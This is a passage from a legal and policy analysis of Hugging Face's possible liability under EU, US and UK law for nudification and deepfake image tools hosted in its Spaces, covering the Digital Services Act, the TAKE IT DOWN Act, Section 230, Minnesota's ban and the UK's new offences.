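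Shultz and colleagues see this as a general weakness of EU law, because most of the harm occurs on small sites. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and report that one in six women members was "depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography". Of the 50 members affected, the researchers found manipulated sexual pictures still online for eight, all of them women. The other 42 were associated with it through links to nudification tools on pages about them, forum requests, or leftover search results.

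### Whether running the Spaces costs Hugging Face its protection

The exemption is for neutral services. According to the recitals of the Digital Services Act, it doesn't protect a company whose active role gives it knowledge of, or control over, the material. It also doesn't cover material the company provides itself.

Hugging Face's own processors often generate the picture. No user uploaded that picture, so one could argue that Hugging Face helped to create it and can't call it stored user content. The company also ranks Spaces, and the Court of Justice held in a 2011 case about eBay that a marketplace loses its neutral position if it helps sellers to optimise or promote their offers.

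In the company's favour, the same recitals list cloud computing as an example of hosting, and cloud companies run their customers' programs. Hugging Face's processors likewise run whatever code the author wrote, automatically and without any employee seeing the picture. In the YouTube case, the court also accepted that automated search and recommendations don't by themselves give a platform knowledge of particular uploads.

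The company's argument is stronger as long as it knows nothing about a particular Space. Supplying the computing power probably doesn't make it liable by itself, because a machine can generate a picture without anyone at the company learning of it. But if a precise notice tells a host that a Space undresses people in images, and the host keeps lending it processors for free, it can hardly call its role passive. It could stop the Space at once by withdrawing them. Courts and authorities can also order a host to end an infringement even if it isn't liable for it.

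### What the authorities did

Loupia reported on 30 July that Sarah El Haïry, France's high commissioner for children, had referred the AI Forensics findings to the Commission, Pharos and Arcom. Pharos is the police platform where the French public reports illegal online content, and it can pass cases to investigators. Arcom regulates broadcasting and online platforms and coordinates enforcement of the Digital Services Act in France.

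Of the three, Arcom may have the most direct authority over Hugging Face as a host. The regulator in the country of a company's main EU establishment is responsible for platforms that aren't very large. For Hugging Face, that country is probably France, because the company has an office in Paris, although its founders set it up in New York.

The Commission said it was examining the findings, Brandstätter (2026) reported the same day in *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content*. Examining a report is a much smaller step than opening formal proceedings. The Commission pointed to the Digital Services Act and to parts of the AI Act due to take effect on 2 August, which did not include the ban on nudification tools.

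None of the three authorities appears to have announced an investigation of Hugging Face by early December 2026. On the first day of the ban, the Commission sent formal questions about nudification apps to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta. It asked how they assess the risk of fuelling gender-based violence and what they do to stop people, including minors, from downloading illegal apps. Hugging Face's absence from the list may reflect the limits of the Commission's powers more than a lack of concern, since all four recipients are very large services that the Commission supervises directly.

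The legal text refers to AI systems of any kind. This avoids the problem Stan raised in July, when Stan argued that a ban on nudification apps would miss the tools on Hugging Face because they don't need to be apps. The argument is more convincing when applied to enforcement, which has so far concentrated on app stores, search and advertising.

### What member states must make a crime

Directive 2024/1385, on violence against women and domestic violence, covers people who share the images. Member states must criminalise producing or altering material so that a person appears to be engaged in sexually explicit activities, and then making it accessible to the public without that person's consent, where this is likely to cause serious harm. They must also criminalise threatening to publish such material to coerce someone. States have until 14 June 2027 to comply.

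The table compares the two laws for realistic pictures of an identifiable adult who didn't consent.

| Picture made with AI | Can the AI Act ban apply to the tool? | Must states criminalise publishing the picture? |
|---|---|---|
| The person in a sex act | Yes | Yes, if serious harm is likely |
| The person nude, in the original pose | Yes | Uncertain |
| The person in a bikini instead of a coat | No | Probably not |
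| A Muslim woman without her hijab | No | Probably not |

The second row is uncertain because of the directive's wording. The offence of sharing intimate material mentions pictures of intimate parts, but the separate offence covering altered pictures mentions only sexually explicit activities. A topless version of an ordinary portrait, like the ones in the July test, shows no such activity. A court might apply the sharing offence to it, and a national parliament can avoid the question by writing a broader law.

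The directive also doesn't require member states to criminalise making such an image and keeping it private, and sending it to one friend may not count as making it accessible to the public. If the AI Act doesn't apply to private users either, EU law leaves each member state to decide whether it is a crime to make a fake nude of a classmate and show it to nobody.

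## Liability in the United States and the United Kingdom

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's ban on nudification tools. Its main law on NCII, the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), punishes people who publish such images and requires platforms to remove them. President Donald Trump signed it on 19 May 2025, and platforms had a year to prepare for the removal requirement.

### Publication and removal under the TAKE IT DOWN Act

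It is a federal crime in the United States to use an online service to "knowingly publish" a digital forgery of an identifiable person. A digital forgery is an intimate picture, made or altered with software, that a reasonable person couldn't tell from a genuine one. If the person depicted is an adult, prosecutors must show that the person didn't consent to the publication and hadn't voluntarily exposed in public what the picture shows. They must also show that the picture isn't a matter of public concern, and that publishing it caused harm or was intended to. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. If the person is a minor, the maximum is three years, and prosecutors must instead prove an intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone. Threatening to publish a forgery is also a crime.

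Making a non-consensual nude image is not a crime under the Take It Down Act, although the University of Florida article on Kevin Butler's research says it is. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs “Take It Down Act” Into Law* (2025) says the criminal part of the Act appears to target users who post such images, not platforms.

The removal duty starts with a written request from the person depicted or someone acting for her. The requester must sign it, give enough information for the platform to find the picture, state a good-faith belief that it isn't consensual, and supply contact details. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the picture and make reasonable efforts to find known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission began enforcing this duty on 19 May 2026 and says each violation can bring a civil penalty of $53,088 (FTC, 2026).

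Hugging Face probably has this duty, which applies to public sites that primarily provide "a forum for user-generated content". The Act's examples of such content include images, games and audio files. They don't include models or code, but the list is open-ended.

The duty, however, does little about image editors. It would apply to a nude sample picture on a model's page or in a public dataset, and to visitors' results that a Space displayed in a public gallery. But a Space normally returns its picture to one visitor's browser, so Hugging Face has no published picture to remove. The duty does not cover the Space or the model itself, because neither is a picture, so a LoRA of a named actress can stay online without breaching it.

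Some lawyers think the Act already goes too far. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, accepts that NCII is a serious and gendered harm but calls the law "a weapon of mass censorship". The Act does give platforms an incentive to remove pictures, because they risk a penalty for wrongly keeping one up but are protected from claims if they take down a lawful one in good faith.

It is unclear how much the Act's criminal provisions deter anyone. Butler's group analysed 282,154 posts on 4chan and 78,308 submissions on Reddit from June to November 2025. Many users knew that laws prohibited what they were doing but weren't concerned, and people on 4chan kept posting the images. The data begin three weeks after Trump signed the Act, so they can't show whether there was less posting than before, and they end before the removal duty applied.

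### Section 230 and pictures that a machine makes

Section 230, a 1996 provision of US communications law, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. The protection doesn't extend to federal crimes, so it matters mostly for private lawsuits and state law. Since a 1997 case involving America Online, courts have generally held that a host keeps the protection even after someone complains about the material. In the EU, by contrast, a precise notice can end a host's exemption from liability.

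Under the statute, a service has no such protection for information that it is responsible for creating or developing "in whole or in part". In a 2008 case about a website for finding flatmates, a federal appeals court asked whether the site had contributed materially to what made the content unlawful. Merely offering neutral tools that users could misuse didn't count as a material contribution.

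Hugging Face could argue that other people contributed everything that made a non-consensual nude image unlawful. The visitor chose the photograph and asked for nudity, the Space author wrote the code, and a developer trained the model. Hugging Face's processors did the same kind of calculation they would do to restore a wedding photo. If owning the processors made the company a co-creator, Amazon and Google would also be co-creators whenever a customer's program produced something illegal on their clouds.

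A victim's lawyer could answer that the model generated the nude body on Hugging Face's hardware, so nobody "provided" it and the company wasn't passing on someone else's picture, as it does with an uploaded file. The lawyer could also point out that Hugging Face lends out the processors free of charge and chooses which Spaces to show first.

Hugging Face's argument for immunity looks somewhat stronger than xAI's over Grok, because the hardware Hugging Face provides contributes nothing specifically sexual. xAI trains and runs its own model and writes its safeguards, so it has much more to do with the resulting images. A Space author who advertises undressing would also struggle to argue that the tool is neutral.

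No court seems to have decided whether Section 230 protects a host that runs other people's image models. The closest recent ruling concerns fraud. Atkins (2026), in *AI Tools May 'Disrobe' Meta Of Section 230 Shield, Judge Says*, reports that in March a federal judge in California found a factual dispute over whether Meta's AI tools had materially contributed to advertisements for an investment scam. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and Meta supplied the AI tools itself. But if other judges also treat material contribution as a question of fact, Hugging Face might have to hand over internal documents and fight a long case before it could win on immunity.

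MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reports on another recent case, in which a judge threw out X's claim that Section 230 overrides a state law on election deepfakes. The ruling is of limited help here because the judge threw out the claim on the ground that X hadn't shown that the law could harm it, according to Weld (2025) in *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law*.

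### Pictures of children under US law

Federal law on CSAM is much stricter than the TAKE IT DOWN Act. It covers pictures altered to make an identifiable minor appear to engage in sexually explicit conduct, and computer-generated pictures that look like a real minor doing so. Possession is a crime, distribution carries at least five years in prison, and Section 230 is not a defence.

The crimes require knowledge, though, so Hugging Face wouldn't be guilty merely because a Space produced such a picture without any employee knowing. Online services must report apparent CSAM to a national clearinghouse once they know of it, but federal law doesn't require them to look for it.

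A nude picture of a minor isn't always child pornography under US federal law. The definition of sexually explicit conduct includes a "lascivious exhibition" of the genitals, and a plain topless picture of a teenager may fall short of that. The TAKE IT DOWN Act fills part of this gap, since its offence for minors covers publishing intimate pictures that are not already child pornography.

In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge of possessing obscene AI-generated images of invented children, because the defendant had kept them at home and the Supreme Court has held that the Constitution protects private possession of obscene material. The government appealed. The judge's reasoning is weaker when someone alters a photograph of a real child, because the child is then a victim.

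### Minnesota's ban and the lawsuits over Grok

Minnesota is the first state to prohibit nudification tools themselves. *Nudification technology* (Davis and Pampuch, 2026) summarises the law for the state's House of Representatives. The law bars anyone who owns or controls a website, app or program from letting people access, download or use it to nudify pictures. Injured people can sue for damages, and the state can seek a penalty of up to $500,000. Software is exempt if the person controlling the output needs substantial technological or artistic skill to use it.

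Minnesota's ban on "nudified" photos fits Hugging Face better than any federal law does. The company controls the website where visitors use the editors, and typing six words takes no artistic skill. Celebrity LoRAs are a harder case. The ban concerns realistic pictures showing an intimate body part that an original photo didn't show, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026), but a LoRA can draw a new picture without any original.

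The law took effect on 1 August 2026, but the state can't currently enforce it. xAI sued in late July, arguing that the ban violates First Amendment free-speech protections. On 4 September, Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law, finding that xAI had waited too long and hadn't shown irreparable harm. Klasfeld (2026), in *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*, quotes him as calling the law a "direct response to the unique harms" of the technology, and notes that the US Justice Department had backed xAI.

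On 2 October a federal appeals court paused Minnesota's ban on nudification technology while xAI appeals. The one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), so it reveals little about whether the ban is constitutional. MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* had predicted a free-speech challenge because the law regulates access to software rather than directly targeting unlawful conduct.

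AI Challenge Watch's summary of *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* lists only First Amendment arguments. Hugging Face could also invoke Section 230, since other people write most of its Spaces. xAI changed Grok in Minnesota once the state's ban took effect, even before the courts ruled, according to *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026).

Other states are using ordinary consumer law. On 23 November 2026 the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies over Grok. Both states allege that the companies misled consumers about safeguards against sexual images, according to Popular AI's *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (2026). Oregon also alleges that Grok's weak safeguards breach the state's trade-practices law, whatever the companies told consumers. The courts haven't decided either case.

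A claim about misleading statements avoids much of the Section 230 problem, because the statements come from the company itself. Such a claim would probably be hard to bring against Hugging Face, whose policy tells users what they may not do but doesn't promise that Spaces have filters. Oregon's other argument, if it succeeds, poses a greater legal risk to a host with unfiltered tools.

Victims have also filed a class action, in January, accusing xAI of failing to build safeguards, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026). KQED describes a plaintiff who alleges that her father used Grok to sexualise pictures of her as a minor. Those pictures never appeared on X, so her claim concerns their creation, which is also how most of the harm from a Space would begin. In 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16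 purpose-built undressing websites.

The DEFIANCE Act, a bill in Congress, would let people sue for damages over forged sexual images of themselves. The Senate passed it in January 2026, but it doesn't appear to have become law. It mainly targets the individuals who make and spread the images, so it would add little to Hugging Face's legal risk.

### British crimes of making a picture and supplying a tool

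Since 6 February 2026, it has been an offence in England and Wales to intentionally create a purported intimate image of another adult without consent, even if the creator shows it to nobody. Requesting such an image is also an offence. The law firm Richard Nelson LLP explains that the request is a crime whether or not anyone makes the image, though a person can avoid conviction by proving a reasonable excuse. The definition of an intimate image is wider than the EU's and includes images of someone wearing only underwear.

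Some of the people who used the AI Forensics decoys might have committed an offence if they were in England, even though they received only an error message. A court would first have to decide whether typing an instruction into a program counts as requesting an image.

Sharing such a picture without consent, or threatening to, was already a crime. Parliament added an offence covering the tools in section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which came into force on 29 June, four weeks before AI Forensics published its findings. A person commits the offence by making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply a thing "for use as a generator of purported intimate images". The Act defines a generator as "a thing for creating, or facilitating the creation of, purported intimate images", and the thing can be a program, electronic information or a service. The maximum sentence is three years,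 and directors can be guilty along with their company if they consented to the offence or connived in it.

Prosecutors need to prove only that a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think that the maker or supplier was providing the thing for making nude images. They don't have to prove what the maker intended. A defendant can avoid conviction by proving that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from making such images without consent.

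The ministers Hanson and Levitt (2026) say in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* that the proposed offence covers apps, websites, AI models and bots, whether people use them for consensual or non-consensual images. They say it targets people who design and supply the tools. The offence applies in England and Wales only.

A Space that offers to undress people clearly falls within the definition. A LoRA whose filename refers to nude pictures of a politician also does, because it is electronic information that facilitates making them. British law handles LoRA files better than the EU's AI Act, which concerns complete systems.

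The British offence is less suited to general editors than the EU ban, which expressly covers a general tool that foreseeably produces NCII and lacks adequate safeguards. The British offence depends on what the tool is for, and a reasonable person would probably say that a background-replacement Space is for replacing backgrounds. That answer might change if, for example, the author knew that most visitors wanted nude pictures and promoted the Space to them. An author who added no filter could hardly claim to have taken all reasonable steps, but that defence only matters if the Space counts as a generator.

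An internet service that stores a user's material is exempt from the offence if it didn't know the material was a generator and promptly removed or disabled it on finding out. To keep the exemption, Hugging Face would need to act when sent a link to a specific LoRA or undressing Space. The exemption may not cover Spaces that Hugging Face runs on its own processors, because running a Space may not count as storing it. Much the same doubt exists in EU law. The company's location could also be an obstacle, since prosecutors would need to show a sufficient connection with England and Wales.

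The Act makes it a separate offence across the UK to possess or supply AI tools made or adapted to create CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years. *Child sexual abuse image-generators*, on the government's legislation site, still marked the offence as "prospective" in August 2026, so it was not yet in force. Possessing AI-generated sexual images of children is already a crime.

### The Online Safety Act

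Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, supervises websites where users share material with one another, search engines and pornography services under the Online Safety Act 2023. Hugging Face very likely belongs to the first group if it has enough British users, because people upload models, pictures and text there for others to find.

It is less certain whether Ofcom can also regulate what a Space generates. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the Act mostly doesn't cover pictures a chatbot makes for one user without searching the internet, so it couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone version of Grok. The exceptions are pictures that users can share on the service and pornographic pictures, which require age checks.

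On that reasoning, a Space's private output would also be mostly outside the Act. But Ofcom had said in an open letter of November 2024 that on sites where people build chatbots for other users, whatever those chatbots produce is user-generated content. A Space is similar, since one user writes it and others use it. If Ofcom applied the same reasoning, Hugging Face would have to assess and reduce the risk of illegal pictures from Spaces. Ofcom doesn't appear to have said whether it would, or to have opened an investigation of the company.

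Parliament and Ofcom have added duties in 2026. MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) reports that the Crime and Policing Act requires companies to remove NCII within 48 hours of being notified and prevent people from uploading it again. The Act also provides for bringing AI chatbots under the rules on illegal content. Ministers intended to make creating and requesting NCII "priority offences", which would require platforms to take measures in advance.

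Ofcom gave platforms until 30 September to adopt hash matching for intimate images or prove they had something equally effective, according to MLex's *Online platforms face UK deadline to curb spread of illegal deepfakes* (2026). Hash matching recognises only known images, so it could find one of those in a dataset but not an image that a Space has just generated.

The age-check rules are easier to enforce, and Ofcom has already fined one nudification site £50,000 for breaking them. An age check keeps some teenagers out but does not protect a woman whose adult colleague uploads her photograph. Fines under the Act can reach £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Hugging Face has revenue of about $100 million, so its limit would be £18 million.

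### What a host should do once it knows

Chau and He (2025), whose article the Joint Economic Committee letter cites, would judge a host by what it does after it learns of harm. They call the companies that control generative AI "landlords of creativity" in their title. Landlords aren't usually liable for everything their tenants do, but they may have to act when they know of a danger and have the power to remove it. Hugging Face has that power over Spaces because it can withdraw the processors.

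How much it should do depends on the cost. American courts sometimes use a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, under which a precaution is reasonable if

$$B < PL$$

Here $B$ is the burden of the precaution, $P$ the probability of harm without it, and $L$ the size of the harm. A monthly capability test of 10,000 image editors might cost about $470,000 a year in computing. If each picture did only $1,000 of harm, the tests would have to prevent 470 pictures a year to justify their cost. In one week, the AI Forensics decoys alone received about 655 requests to sexualise someone, although some of the people in the pictures may have been AI-generated. These rough figures suggest that cost is not a good reason to do nothing.

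Opponents of liability worry more about its effect on small developers than about what Hugging Face would pay. Almost any good image-editing model can undress someone in a photo if nobody adds a filter. If hosts were liable for every misuse, their safest policy would be to reject image models from students and small laboratories, who can't pay for legal advice or testing.

This is a strong objection to a law that makes a host liable regardless of what it knew. It is much weaker against a duty to remove a named undressing tool after a complaint, or to require a default filter in editors that have failed a test, because neither duty stops a researcher from publishing a model.

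Users may also move to other platforms. Butler's group found that people who make these images adapt to enforcement and exchange tutorials and models through private messaging apps such as Telegram and Session. But after Civitai's ban, only about a tenth of the deleted models turned up on Hugging Face within two months. Other models may have gone elsewhere, but a person without technical skill would have had more trouble finding and running them. Butler's group still suggests intervening at public model repositories.

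Driving people away from Hugging Face would have a drawback, because Hugging Face would probably answer a notice that a host in a country with weak enforcement would ignore. The drawback is small if those who leave mainly want undressing tools, and much larger if ordinary model developers leave with them. Rules that depend on notice are less likely to drive developers away, but they work badly when the woman in the picture never learns which tool someone used. Hosts would therefore have to test some tools themselves or accept reports from groups like AI Forensics.

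### A colleague's photograph in a general-purpose Space

Suppose a man takes a colleague's portrait from their employer's website, uploads it to a photo-editing Space and asks for a topless version. The Space has no filter and runs on Hugging Face's free processors. Its author presents it as a tool for changing backgrounds. The colleague is an adult and does not know about the request.

| | United States | England and Wales |
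|---|---|---|
| User, keeping the picture | No federal crime under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, though some states punish creation | Crime of creating the image |
| User, posting it online | Up to two years in prison if the posting caused or was meant to cause harm | A further crime of sharing it |
| Space author | Lawsuits, and Minnesota's ban if the courts revive it | Up to three years in prison, but only if the Space counts as a generator |
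| Model developer | Lawsuits, with a more distant link to the harm | The same offence, but unlikely for a general model |
| Hugging Face | Lawsuits and state action, with a fairly good defence under Section 230 | Little criminal risk before it knows of an illegal tool, and possible duties under the Online Safety Act |

In the United States, the man's risk depends heavily on where he lives and on whether and how he shares the picture. Transformer notes that creating NCII is illegal only in certain states. If he posts the picture where other colleagues can see it, the federal offence very likely applies. It is less clear whether the offence covers sending it privately to one friend, because a court would have to decide whether that is publishing.

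The Space author could face a negligence claim in either country for releasing an editor without a filter. The colleague would have to prove that the author owed her a duty of care and that a filter would have prevented the picture. In the United States, the author would also invoke Section 230, arguing that the man asked for the nudity and the Space was a neutral tool. A hobbyist would probably have little money for damages, which gives the colleague's lawyer a reason to sue Hugging Face as well.

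A model developer faces more legal risk if it trained the model specifically to produce nudity from photographs. In England, that could amount to making or adapting a generator, and in the United States it would weaken the argument that the model is neutral. A developer that released a general image editor and warned Space authors to add a filter would be much safer in both countries.

If the colleague finds out and sends Hugging Face the address of the Space, the 48-hour duty in the American Act still doesn't apply, because her picture isn't on the site. Section 230 would probably still protect the company if it left the Space running. In England, the complaint would matter more if the Space advertised undressing, because the company would then know that it was hosting a generator. If the Space were a background editor, the company could reply that the tool isn't a generator, but ignoring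 the complaint would be hard to reconcile with any duty to reduce illegal content.

She may never get that far, because the picture usually doesn't show which Space made it. If the man keeps it on his own computer, he has still committed a crime in England, but neither she nor the police are likely to find out. If he shows it to someone at work, his messages and browser history may show which Space he used.
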